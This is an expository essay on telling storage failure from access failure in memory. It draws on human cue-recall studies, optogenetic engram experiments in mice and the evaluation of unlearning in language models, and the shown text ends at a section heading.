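# Storage failure versus access failure in models that appear to have forgotten

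## Two ways a memory can fail

Forgetting is losing the ability to recall something once learned, and it can happen in two ways. In a storage failure, the information is gone from the brain, or from the numbers that make up a computer model. In an access failure, the information is still there, but the cue or question used does not bring it out. The two look the same from outside, because no answer comes in either case. Théodule Ribot, a French psychologist who wrote on amnesia in the nineteenth century, thought that either the record of the past had vanished, or it persisted but could no longer be revived. He concluded, "We are not in a position to decide between these two hypotheses." *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* (de Hoz, Martin and Morris, 2004) quotes this passage at the start of its attempt to decide between them.

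The same difficulty arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers sometimes alter a trained model so that it stops stating a particular fact, because the fact is private, dangerous or out of date. Suppose a model has learned the full name of an invented author, born in Kuwait City in 1956, and developers then train it further to remove that name. When asked who the author is, the model no longer gives its old answer. The further training may have destroyed the name, or it may only have stopped the model from beginning the sentence in which the name used to appear.

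*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a simple further test. The experimenters gave the altered models each question along with the opening words of its answer, stopping just before the name. The models filled in the right name about nine times in ten, so most of those names had survived. The others may be gone, or they may need a cue that nobody has tried.

### Available and accessible

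*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) is the classic demonstration that people can fail to recall something that is still in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone played recorded word lists to high-school students around Toronto and analysed the results of 929 of them. Each student heard one list once. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, sorted into categories of one, two or four words. The recording named each category before its words, for example "weapons" before bomb and cannon, and "crimes" before treason and theft. The students knew that only the words counted, not the category names. Half of each class then received a booklet of blank numbered lines, while the other half received one that listed the category names.

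Before opening their booklets, both halves of a class had heard the same recording under the same conditions, so on average they held the same information. Any gap in recall had to come from the cue. On the 48-word list with one word per category, the students given category names recalled 19.8 more words than those given blank lines, a gain of 126 percent (roughly 35 words against 16). Tulving and Pearlstone called the information that memory holds *available*, and the part of it that comes out under given conditions *accessible*. The extra words were available to the students with blank lines but not accessible.

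A category cue could raise scores through guessing, since someone who reads "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering anything. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the size of this effect using the list on which the cue gave the smallest reliable benefit. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without, counting both right and wrong words. Based on word-association norms, each guess had about a 5 percent chance of matching a word on the list, so guessing would add about 0.16 correct words. Students with cues actually recalled 1.7 more correct words. The estimate is rough, but guessing would have to add about ten times as many correct words to explain that gap.

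On lists with several words per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they recalled at all, whether or not they saw the category names. The names helped them recall more categories, but not more words from each one. Even with the names as cues, students missed about a quarter of the 48 words on the list with one word per category. Those words may have decayed, or a stronger cue might have recovered them. Tulving and Pearlstone had to leave both possibilities open because their method can show that a word was in memory but not that it was gone.

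People's recall can also change without a new cue. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment of Tulving's in which people tried to recall the same list three times in a row, and only about half of the words came back on all three attempts. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a memory is inaccessible, let alone that it is no longer stored.

### Lost, unreachable, never learned, withheld

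A claim of storage failure is logically stronger than a claim of access failure. An access failure depends on the cue, so the same word may be unrecoverable from a blank line but recoverable from a category name. A storage failure implies that no cue would work, because the memory is gone. One successful cue therefore refutes a claim of storage failure, but no finite number of unsuccessful cues can prove it. Between these two cases, a memory can be partly damaged and respond only to stronger cues than it once needed.

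Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain an *engram*. *United states of amnesia* credits the idea to Richard Semon, who proposed in 1904 that experience leaves enduring changes in specific neurons and that reactivating those neurons produces recall. Neurons that carry part of the trace are called *engram cells*. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023) explain in *Engram neurons* that experimenters usually want to see at least two of four properties before calling a neuron an engram cell: activity during learning, a lasting physical change afterwards, renewed activity during recall, and a causal role in recall. Some engrams, called *silent engrams*, produce recall when an experimenter stimulates their cells directly but not when natural cues appear.

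Neuroscientists disagree over which failure explains ordinary forgetting. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* argues for degradation in storage. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* calls engram loss the standard view but argues for failed retrieval instead. The dispute has lasted partly for the reason Ribot gave: researchers infer forgetting from failed retrieval, and a failed attempt does not show which stage went wrong.

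A person or model can also fail to give an answer without having forgotten it. They may never have learned the fact, or they may be able to recall it but not state it. For example, a person may be keeping a secret, and developers can train a language model to reply "I do not know" to chosen questions.

| Condition | Held the fact before? | Holds it now? | What would bring the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
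| Never learned | No | No | Teaching it |
| Storage failure | Yes | No | Teaching it again |
| Access failure | Yes | Yes | A better cue |
| Declining to answer | Yes | Yes | Removing the reason or the training behind the refusal |

Telling a storage failure from a fact never learned requires a record of the model's earlier state, such as a copy from before the change. Declining is harder to tell apart, because a model can be trained to refuse under any of the other three conditions. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) raises this as an open problem in checking whether a model has forgotten. If the model always abstains when asked about a person, its abstention doesn't show what it still holds.

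### How a language model produces a fact

A language model predicts how a text continues. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. GPT-2 XL, small by present standards, has 1.5 billion of them. The weights hold everything a model keeps from its training.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. At layer $l$ the model updates the vector of token $i$ by adding two contributions to it:

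$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The vector $h_i^{(l)}$ is the *hidden state* of that token at that layer. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which draws information from the hidden states of that token and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into the *next-token distribution*, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A model that has learned the fact gives "Seattle" a high probability, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

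If anything in the model corresponds to an engram, it is a pattern in the weights. Hidden states are more like the brain activity of someone trying to remember, because the model computes them anew for each prompt and then discards them. They depend on both the weights and the prompt, so information found in a hidden state may have come from the prompt.

A model's output distribution also contains more information than the printed answer. Maini and colleagues point out that a model can start to answer wrongly while still giving the right answer as much probability as before. Repeated sampling takes many draws to rule out a word. If a word does not appear in 20 random draws, its chance per draw could still be as high as about 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent bound.

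Access failures are common even in models that nobody has tampered with. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to the answer, either alone or followed by a question. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the direction, going from the second thing named in the passage to the first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 percent of them without writing out their reasoning before answering. An ordinary accuracy score would not have distinguished these failures from facts the models had never encoded.

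### Editing and unlearning

*Knowledge editing* is a targeted change to a model's weights meant to replace one fact with another. Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle), and their method ROME alters one weight matrix so that the model completes "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". Its successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once. A good edit should also hold when the prompt is reworded and should not change facts about neighbouring subjects.

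To measure this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true fact, such as that Pierre Curie's field was physics, with a false replacement to which the unedited model assigns a low probability, such as that it was medicine. The records also include rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. An edit succeeds on the main score when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. A model that gave medicine a probability of 0.5 and physics 0.4 would pass, so a perfect score is little evidence of what happened to the old fact.

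*Unlearning* aims at removal without replacement. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the goal exactly. The training data consist of a *forget set* and a *retain set*, and the altered model should behave like a model trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would achieve this by definition, but it usually costs too much, so developers use cheaper approximations:

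- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, making its text less and less probable.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also pushes that probability down, but with a force that fades once an example has become unlikely.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those for other text near their original values.

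*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) ranks gradient ascent among the most widely adopted methods, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) does the same for RMU. Gradient ascent used alone soon wrecks the whole model, which then outputs gibberish; Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to slow that collapse. Other methods simply train the model to reply "I don't know". None of these methods has a training objective that refers to the stored trace. Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probability of an output, and RMU acts on hidden states, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains. Training changes the weights in whatever way meets the objective, which may or may not destroy the fact.

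The standard test bed is TOFU, the dataset that includes the Kuwaiti author. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, trained models on all of them, and then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from that training. Training a second model on only the remaining authors, for comparison, also takes little compute. Maini and colleagues tried four forgetting methods, including gradient ascent. When there were two authors to forget, a statistical test could still distinguish every treated model from the model that had never been trained on those authors.

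### What a test of storage has to do

A test of storage checks whether the trace of a fact survives when the fact no longer comes out. A *false positive* is a positive result when there is no trace, and a *false negative* is a negative result when a trace remains. Either error is easy to avoid if one ignores the other. For example, a test that gives a positive result for every fact will never produce a false negative. For a hospital that wants a patient's records removed from a model, the false negative is the dangerous error because it clears for release a model that still holds them. For a scientist who claims that a memory survived amnesia, the false positive is the more harmful error because it supports a claim that is wrong.

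Tests of storage give false negatives mostly when their cues are weak. If Tulving and Pearlstone's blank booklet is treated as a test of storage, it missed about twenty surviving words per student on the longest list. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report what may be the same thing in a language model. They made Llama 3 unlearn TOFU authors in English, then tested it on translated versions of the dataset. The model met TOFU's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script.

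Their criterion tests whether the altered model's answers differ statistically from those of a model never trained on the authors, but damage can cause a difference just as memory can. In Lizzo and Heck's comparison of methods, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's general usefulness score to zero, and the damaged model failed the criterion by a wider margin than the unaltered one. The Hindi result is therefore consistent with a surviving trace but does not prove that one exists.

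False positives occur when the right answer comes from something other than the old trace. Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to them. Tulving and Pearlstone had already avoided recognition tests because such tests show the whole item. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, measured the problem in language models. They gave models definitions and asked for the word. When a model failed to produce a word in 21 attempts, they offered it four options, and it usually picked the right one. But when they replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly fitted the definition, the models chose the replacement 28 to 41 percent of the time, against 25 percent for chance, so part of their success came from working out which option suited the definition.

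Xia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a cue that leaves the model to produce the word itself. Qwen2.5-72B had answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of unilateralism. Told that the word began with u, it answered "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 samples. It never gave that answer in another 20 samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter. Across six models, the correct first letter raised success on English words by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. This nearly repeats the 1966 experiment with a machine as the subject, and it is good evidence that the words were available. It is not proof because, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, a model might use the letter to narrow a search for words that fit the definition, without retrieving a stored link between the word and the definition.

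A cue can also teach new information, so an amnesic animal that finds food after being shown where it is may have just learned the location. De Hoz and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish new learning from recall. They trained rats to find a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water and then destroyed part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory of places. Two weeks after training, the rats searched at random. At the end of that test, the platform rose in its old position for half of the rats and on the opposite side of the pool for the other half. An hour later, both groups searched the old position equally strongly, which showed that the reminder had brought back the old memory. If it had taught them a new location, the second group should have searched the opposite side. The same rats also learned nothing from a single trial in an unfamiliar pool.

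The reminder did not help rats whose whole hippocampus had been destroyed. They searched at random both before and after it. De Hoz and colleagues could not say whether these rats had lost the memory itself, because it might be stored elsewhere in the brain and need some working hippocampus to be retrieved.

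## Experiments that reactivate the cells of a lost memory

A reminder only works on a brain that can still use it, but neuroscientists now have a way to skip the reminder. They label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something, wait until the mouse shows no sign of remembering it, and then make the labelled neurons fire by shining light on them. If the mouse goes back to behaving as it did before it forgot, that counts in favour of an access failure. (The nearest equivalent in a language model is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's hidden states while it runs.)

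### Labelling the cells and driving them with light

Most of these experiments use contextual fear conditioning. A mouse explores a distinctive box and gets a few electric shocks through the floor. When it returns to the box later, it *freezes* (stops moving), and the experimenters record the percentage of time it spends frozen. A mouse that has forgotten the shocks walks around as usual.

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, produced this freezing without the box. They worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where only 2 to 4 percent of the main cells become active in any one place, and where different places activate different cells. Their method has four steps:

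1. Neurons switch on a gene called c-fos soon after they have been active. The mice carry an added gene that makes a protein, tTA, whenever c-fos comes on, so recently active neurons contain tTA.
2. A virus carries another gene into the dentate gyrus. This one makes channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that opens under blue light and causes the neuron to fire, along with a fluorescent tag. It stays off until tTA binds to it.
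3. The mice eat food containing the drug doxycycline, which stops tTA from binding. The experimenters remove the drug a day or two before training, so that cells active during training make the channel, and put it back afterwards to stop the labelling.
4. Days later, an optical fibre in the brain delivers pulses of blue light, usually 20 per second, and the labelled cells fire.

The label is not very precise, because it also marks cells that were active in the home cage while the mouse was off the drug. With a two-day gap in the drug and light on one side of the brain, Liu and colleagues' mice froze about 15 percent of the time. A one-day gap raised this to about 25 percent, and light on both sides with the two-day gap raised it to about 35 percent. Mice that return to the box where they got the shocks typically freeze about 60 percent of the time. The label was still present after five days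 but gone by thirty.

To check that the freezing came from the memory, Liu and colleagues put 12 mice through the same procedure without shocks and gave another 12 the fluorescent tag without the channel. Light did not make either group freeze. Five more mice had cells labelled in one place and received shocks in another. They formed a fear memory, but light did not make them freeze because it activated the cells labelled in the place where they had not been shocked.

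### Light in amnesic mice

All of those mice could remember the box anyway, but Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, tried the method on mice that could not. A new memory takes time to become stable, a process called *consolidation*. Drugs that stop cells from making proteins during that time cause amnesia for whatever the animal has just learned. The usual explanation was a storage failure, in which the brain could not make the memory last without new proteins.

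 The mice learned to fear a box in which they got shocks (the shock box), while their active dentate gyrus cells took up the label. Straight after training, ten mice received an injection of saline and eight received anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The tests took three days:

- One day after training, the mice went back to the shock box. The anisomycin group froze much less than the saline group.
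- On the second day they went into a different box for twelve minutes, with the light off and on in alternate three-minute periods. Neither group froze while the light was off. Both froze while it was on, and Ryan and colleagues found no difference between them.
- On the third day they returned to the shock box, and the anisomycin group still had amnesia.

So the light triggered the fear response without repairing whatever kept the shock box from triggering it. The groups were small enough that a moderate difference between them could have gone undetected, but Ryan and colleagues got the same result with cycloheximide, another protein synthesis inhibitor. They also got it when they measured avoidance instead of freezing, as 10 anisomycin mice and 12 saline mice equally avoided the part of an arena where the light came on. In another experiment, with nine mice per group, they trained mice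 to fear a tone and labelled cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Activating those cells with light also restored the fear response.

The channelrhodopsin label is itself a protein, so a drug that blocks protein synthesis could have prevented the labelling. However, Ryan and colleagues counted similar numbers of labelled cells in both groups, and recordings showed that light made dentate gyrus neurons fire in both. The dose was still high enough to reduce another protein that active neurons make.

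### What the drug changed in the cells

Neurons pass signals to each other at synapses, many of which sit on tiny bumps called *dendritic spines*. Learning normally strengthens some synapses and adds spines, and neuroscientists had long suspected that these changes were the stored memory.

Ryan and colleagues recorded from pairs of dentate gyrus cells, one labelled and one not, while stimulating the fibres that reach them from the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input. A day after training, the labelled cells of saline mice had stronger synapses and more spines than the unlabelled cells. The anisomycin mice showed neither difference. When Ryan and colleagues gave the drug 24 hours after training instead, it did not cause amnesia, and the stronger synapses and extra spines remained.

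The connections between engram cells did survive the early injection. The dentate gyrus sends its output to a neighbouring region called CA3, and Ryan and colleagues labelled the cells in both regions that had been active during training. When they stimulated the labelled dentate gyrus fibres, labelled CA3 cells were more likely to respond than unlabelled ones, whether or not the animals had received anisomycin.

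Ryan and colleagues found the same pattern in whole animals, with three or four mice per group. The shock box reactivated fewer engram cells in CA3 and the amygdala of anisomycin mice than of saline mice. The number was still above chance, presumably because the amnesia was incomplete. Shining light on the dentate gyrus raised it to normal. They concluded that the pattern of connections may hold the memory, while strengthened synapses let natural cues reach it. Other researchers dispute how much of this conclusion follows from recovery by light.

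### A case with nothing to recover

Ryan and colleagues also labelled cells in eight mice that explored the box without getting shocks. Four of the mice received saline and four received anisomycin. Light did not make these mice freeze, so activating a set of dentate gyrus cells is not frightening in itself.

It is still possible that shining light on any cells that were active around the time of a shock makes a mouse freeze, whether or not the mouse has stored a memory. The saline and anisomycin mice would then both freeze, the mice without shocks would not, and all the results so far would be the same.

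To rule this out, one needs mice that had both the label and the shocks but stored no memory. Ryan and colleagues produced them by silencing the hippocampal region CA1 during conditioning, using an engineered receptor that lets a drug quiet the cells carrying it. The dentate gyrus lies upstream of CA1, so its cells could still take up the label. When they later activated those cells with light, the mice showed no recall.

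The CA1 mice are the control that makes the anisomycin result informative. They are a known case of storage failure, and the test was negative, as it should be. Without such a case, a positive result could mean only that the mouse had been shocked, rather than that its memory had survived. Strictly speaking, though, the CA1 mice never learned the association, so they don't show how the test would respond to a memory that formed properly and then mostly decayed.

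Another experiment tested whether the surviving trace was about a particular place. Ryan and colleagues labelled cells while mice explored a harmless box, then gave 11 of the mice anisomycin and 11 saline. Later they shocked the mice while using light to activate the labelled cells. Both groups then froze in the box they had explored, even without the light, but not in a different box. Control mice that got no light during the shocks froze in neither box. The cells must have kept some link to the explored box despite the anisomycin, because otherwise activating them during the shocks would not have made the mice fear that box.

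### Silent engrams

The 2015 experiments left open how long such a memory lasts and whether the connections are needed for recall. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) investigated both questions in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* and named the silent engram. They repeated the anisomycin experiment with light at two, five or eight days after training, using 8 to 12 mice per group. At every delay, light restored freezing, the shortage of spines persisted, and the connections from the dentate gyrus to engram cells in CA3 and the amygdala remained.

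When the light was reduced to a quarter of full laser power, saline mice still froze but anisomycin mice did not. The weak light had activated the labelled dentate gyrus cells equally well in both groups, but fewer engram cells further along the pathway responded in the anisomycin mice. At half power the difference disappeared. A silent engram therefore differs from a normal engram that has only lost its natural cue. It needs stronger stimulation, which fits with its weaker synapses.

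Roy and colleagues tested the connections directly by using tetanus toxin to block the output of chosen engram cells. Light still produced recall when they blocked the input from the entorhinal cortex to the dentate gyrus, but blocking the output from the dentate gyrus to CA3 prevented it in both saline-treated and anisomycin-treated mice. This is good evidence that recall by light depends on the downstream connections as well as on activity in the labelled cells.

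The same experiment also produced a clear false negative. Saline mice with the blocked output still froze normally in the shock box, so they had the memory and could use it, but light on the dentate gyrus did not trigger recall. In the shock box, they probably relied on the entorhinal cortex's direct route to CA3. The pulse rate can cause the same error. In CA1, the standard 20 pulses per second had failed to produce recall in earlier work, but Ryan and colleagues got it with four per second in both saline and anisomycin mice. Failure to recover a memory with light is therefore weak evidence of a storage failure unless the same stimulation works in animals known to remember.

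Until then, recovery had lasted only while the light was on. Roy and colleagues got a longer-lasting effect by repairing the cells. In mice that had received anisomycin in CA1, they made the engram cells there produce extra PAK1, a protein that promotes spine growth. Five days after training, spine density was back to normal, and the mice froze more in the shock box without any light. Susumu Tonegawa, who led the laboratory, told MIT News that the idea that memory is stored in connections went against the accepted view that it is stored in the strength of synapses.

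### Disease, infancy, time and lost sleep

Anisomycin amnesia is artificial, so it matters whether light also restores memories that fail for other reasons. Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer’s*, had already tested this in mice with mutations linked to inherited Alzheimer's disease. At seven months old, these mice remembered the shock box an hour after training but not a day later. Light on their labelled dentate gyrus cells made them freeze as much as healthy mice, with nine mice per group. They failed again in the shock box the next day, and repeated rounds of light did not make the recovery last.

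Strengthening the synapses did help. Roy and colleagues labelled the entorhinal cortex cells that had been active during training and stimulated their fibres in the dentate gyrus with 100 pulses of light per second, a pattern that strengthens synapses. Spine density returned to normal and the mice froze in the shock box without further light, and this lasted until at least six days after training. Killing the dentate gyrus engram cells afterwards reduced the freezing, so the recovery depended on the original cells. Stimulating the incoming fibres indiscriminately did not produce the recovery.

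These results may not carry over to patients. A researcher at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science objected on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's research, that the mice do not model early Alzheimer's disease, because in people neurodegeneration has already begun by that stage. Roy and colleagues expected that storage might also fail as the disease advanced. *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits* (Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues, 2025) reports restoring memory in another mouse model of Alzheimer's, using a drug-activated receptor instead of light.

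Healthy animals also forget most of what happens to them in infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023) gave 17-day-old mice shocks in a box. The mice remembered the box one day later but not eight days later, while adults remembered it at both times. The usual label would have faded long before the mice grew up, so Power and colleagues used one that permanently alters the DNA of cells active during training. At 63 days old, the mice froze when light activated the cells labelled in infancy. Mice that had been in the box as infants without shocks did not.

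That recovery depended on the light, but Power and colleagues also produced a lasting one. They used light to reactivate the cells that had been active when infant mice explored a harmless box, while shocking the same mice, now adults, in a different place. The mice later froze in the box from their infancy without the light, but not in a different box. The fear was new, so the recovered memory was of the box itself. Recovering it also took new learning, much as in Ryan and colleagues' experiment with the harmless box.

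Adult mice remember shocks for a long time, which makes ordinary forgetting in adults harder to study with shocks. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* used objects instead. Mice prefer to explore new objects, so a mouse that remembers an object spends less time on it than on a new one. The mice showed this preference a day after seeing the objects but not after two weeks. By then, their engram cells had fewer spines and were less likely to become active again during the test.

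Three minutes of light on the labelled cells just before the two-week test restored the preference. The evidence is weaker than for fear memory. There were eight mice with light and eleven without, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in their preference scores, 0.002 to 0.34, barely excludes zero. The comparison mice received no light, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the engram cells from any effect of the light itself. The test immediately followed the light, so it did not establish that the recovery lasted. Repeated exposure to the original objects over several days did produce persistent recall.

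*Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (Sarma, Paraciani and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of lasting recovery from light alone. Mice met an unfamiliar mouse alongside a familiar cagemate and spent more time exploring the stranger. Those that then slept normally explored the two equally the next day, because the stranger was no longer new. Mice kept awake for six hours after the meeting still treated it as a stranger. Shining light on their labelled dentate gyrus cells five to ten minutes before the test restored recognition. The same light had no effect in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive channel.

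In another experiment, Sarma and colleagues gave the light three days after the meeting and waited until day five to test the mice. The mice recognised the stranger without any more light. Mice that had instead received only roflumilast, a drug that raises levels of a signalling molecule involved in memory, did not. The same drug worked when given half an hour before a test, so its effect, unlike the light's, was temporary. Sarma and colleagues also retested some of their earlier mice on day six and found that all of them recognised the stranger. This result is weaker because all of those mice had received light at some point and had met the stranger again during the first test, which may have taught them who it was. It remains unclear why light has a lasting effect on social memories but not on fear memories.

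If a test treats a mouse's lack of interest as a sign of memory, anything that makes the mouse less curious will look like remembering. To control for this, Sarma and colleagues had sleep-deprived mice meet two strangers on different days and labelled the cells active during only one of the meetings. At the test, reactivating those cells with light made the mice treat the stranger from that meeting as familiar, but they still investigated the other one.

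## What recovery by stimulation proves about storage

In 2015, when Ryan and colleagues published the anisomycin experiments, Tonegawa told MIT that most researchers blamed amnesia on a failure of storage and that they were probably wrong. "Amnesia is a problem of retrieval impairment," he said. Getting from a mouse that freezes under blue light to that conclusion takes three premises:

1. Stimulating the labelled cells makes the animal do what it had learned to do.
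2. The behaviour comes from that particular memory.
3. The stimulation does not itself supply the missing information.

If all three premises are true, the information was in the brain before the stimulation. The experiments support the premises about the behaviour and the particular memory fairly well. The premise that the stimulation supplies no information is harder to defend, because the light acts only on the cells that the experimenters labelled.

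### Freezing and remembering

In *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) wrote that researchers were becoming able to identify and manipulate individual memories. Hardt and Sossin (2020), in *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, object that the experiments have only demonstrated control over behaviour. A mouse may freeze under the light without feeling fear. The stimulation also differs from ordinary recall. When a mouse explores a box, cells that represent different places in it fire in sequence, whereas the light makes all the labelled cells fire at once. Natural recall also reactivates a much smaller share of the cells that were active during training.

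This worry predates the technique. In *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, Nader (2006) complained that researchers were treating recovered performance as if it were recovered memory.

The objection limits what anyone can say about the mouse's experience, but it is less of a problem for a claim about storage. That claim requires only that training made a lasting change to the brain and that a behaviour depends on that change. Light made shocked mice freeze but not unshocked mice, so the shocks must have had a lasting effect, whatever the mice felt. The experiments also measured other behaviours, and a flaw specific to freezing could not explain why mice avoided part of an arena or lost interest in a mouse they had met before.

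### Which memory the light brings back

Freezing is a crude signal because a mouse would freeze in the same way whether it remembered this box, remembered another box or felt a general sense of danger. The controls rule out some of these possibilities. Light on cells labelled in a safe place did not cause freezing, even in mice that had received shocks elsewhere. Light also did not cause freezing in the mice whose CA1 the experimenters had silenced during training. The two-strangers experiment of Sarma and colleagues is more specific, because light on the cells from one meeting changed how the mouse treated that stranger but not the other.

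Hardt and Sossin also object that the set of hippocampal neurons involved in a spatial memory changes over time, with only about 15 percent overlap when researchers track a memory for 30 days. One set of neurons can also take part in many memories. Hippocampal spines disappear within one to two weeks, so either memories normally leave the hippocampus by then or other cells take them over.

Power and colleagues made adult mice freeze by using light to stimulate cells labelled 46 days earlier, in infancy. The cells had apparently kept a link to fear. This supports the view that the memory was still stored, but the light may have activated a pathway to freezing that the brain would no longer use on its own.

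### What the label supplies

The light pulses carry no information about shocks, because the same pulses do nothing in a mouse that explored the box without being shocked. But they act only on certain cells, which are chosen using the label, the experimenters' record of which cells were active during training. An amnesic mouse may have lost this information, so that seeing and smelling the box no longer activates the right cells.

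Suppose a model appears to have forgotten a fact, but researchers recover it by stimulating the internal activations they recorded when the model could still recall it. The recovery proves that the fact was still stored, but not that the model could have retrieved it without the stimulation.

Recall in the shock box depends on two links:

$$\text{box} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{engram cells} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{freezing}$$

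The light activates the cells directly, bypassing the link from the box to the cells. If the mouse then freezes, the link from the cells to freezing must have survived, but the experiment doesn't show whether the bypassed link did too.

The label does a lot of the work of finding the memory. Only a few percent of dentate gyrus cells become active in any one place. Specifying which 30 cells out of 1,000 were active takes about 190 bits of information, because

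$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{30} \approx 190.$$

Observing whether a mouse freezes yields at most one bit, so the experimenters put far more information into the test than they get out of it. This does not mean that the label contains the fear, because most of those 190 bits have nothing to do with danger.

The philosopher Sarah Robins analyses this kind of intervention in *Memory and Optogenetic Intervention* (2022). Semon, who introduced the term *engram*, used a separate word, *ecphory*, for the process that reactivates an engram. An ordinary memory test depends on both the engram and ecphory, so a failure could come from either. Optogenetics, the control of neurons with light, lets experimenters act on the engram without ecphory. Robins treats this as an advance, and it is one for determining whether an engram exists. But an experiment that leaves out ecphory cannot show that the animal still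 had what it needed to reach the engram.

Robins, in *Memory Traces and Engrams*, also objects to using "memory trace" and "engram" interchangeably. Philosophers use "memory trace" for a mental state that remembering requires, while neuroscientists use "engram" for the neural mechanism that retains information. Cells that can make a mouse freeze are good candidates for an engram, but this doesn't settle whether the mouse has a memory trace of being shocked in that box.

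The mouse learned that *this box* is dangerous, so the link from the box to certain cells may be part of what it learned, along with the link from those cells to danger. If its brain has kept the second link but lost the first, then some of the stored information is gone, and the forgetting is not only an access failure.

Najenson (2021), in *What have we learned about the engram?*, criticises the silent engram hypothesis on similar grounds. The hypothesis holds that synaptic strength matters only for retrieval, and Najenson argues that this is a misunderstanding of accessibility. One reason to agree is that Ryan and colleagues found the strengthened synapses where fibres from the entorhinal cortex meet the engram cells. If training strengthened those synapses so that the conditioning box would activate the cells, their strength is itself a record of something learned, and a drug that prevents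 the strengthening prevents some storage.

The link from the box to the labelled cells seems to have been weak rather than absent. After Ryan and colleagues paired light with shocks, mice given anisomycin froze in a box they had explored earlier, even with the light off, so the box alone must have activated the labelled cells. But part of that link could predate the earlier visit, because the wiring of a mouse's brain may make a given box excite much the same cells each time.

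The PAK1 experiment is better evidence. Roy and colleagues chose which cells would make the extra protein, but not which of each cell's inputs would recover. The mice still froze more in the shock box without light stimulation, so information about which inputs mattered had probably survived in the brain.

### Recovery without a label

Treatments that involve no label avoid the problem. Roflumilast, given half an hour before a test, helped sleep-deprived mice recognise a mouse they had met before. A drug that spreads through the brain contains no record of which cells were active during the meeting, so if it brings back the memory, the mouse must have kept that record too. However, a drug can also change mood or curiosity, and the two-strangers control was done with light rather than the drug.

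Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues base their case on a stranger treatment of this kind, a second dose of the drug that caused the amnesia. Their commentary *Rehebbilitating Memory* cites experiments in which giving a protein synthesis inhibitor again shortly before the test reversed the amnesia. This worked whether the first dose had followed training or a later reactivation of the memory, and whether the drug went into the bloodstream or directly into the brain.

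Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues agree with Ryan and Tonegawa that the amnesia is a failure of retrieval, but they disagree about the cause. Ryan and Tonegawa hold that the drug blocks physical changes that natural cues need to reach the memory. Gisquet-Verrier and colleagues point out that the second dose restored recall even though the first had prevented those changes. They think a memory can be modified while it is active, and that the internal state the drug produces becomes attached to it. The animal then remembers poorly unless it is in that state again, an effect known as *state-dependent memory*.

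Neither explanation easily accounts for the other's evidence. A mismatched internal state does not easily explain why extra PAK1 improved recall without putting the mice back into the drugged state, or why light restored memories in Alzheimer's mice that had never received the drug. It is also hard to see how a drug that blocks protein synthesis could repair missing spines within minutes. Weak synapses and a mismatched internal state might both make a memory harder to reach, and their effects could add up. If the second-dose results are sound, they are stronger evidence than the light results that the animal still holds the whole memory, because the drug carries no information about where that memory is stored.

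### Partial loss and false recovery

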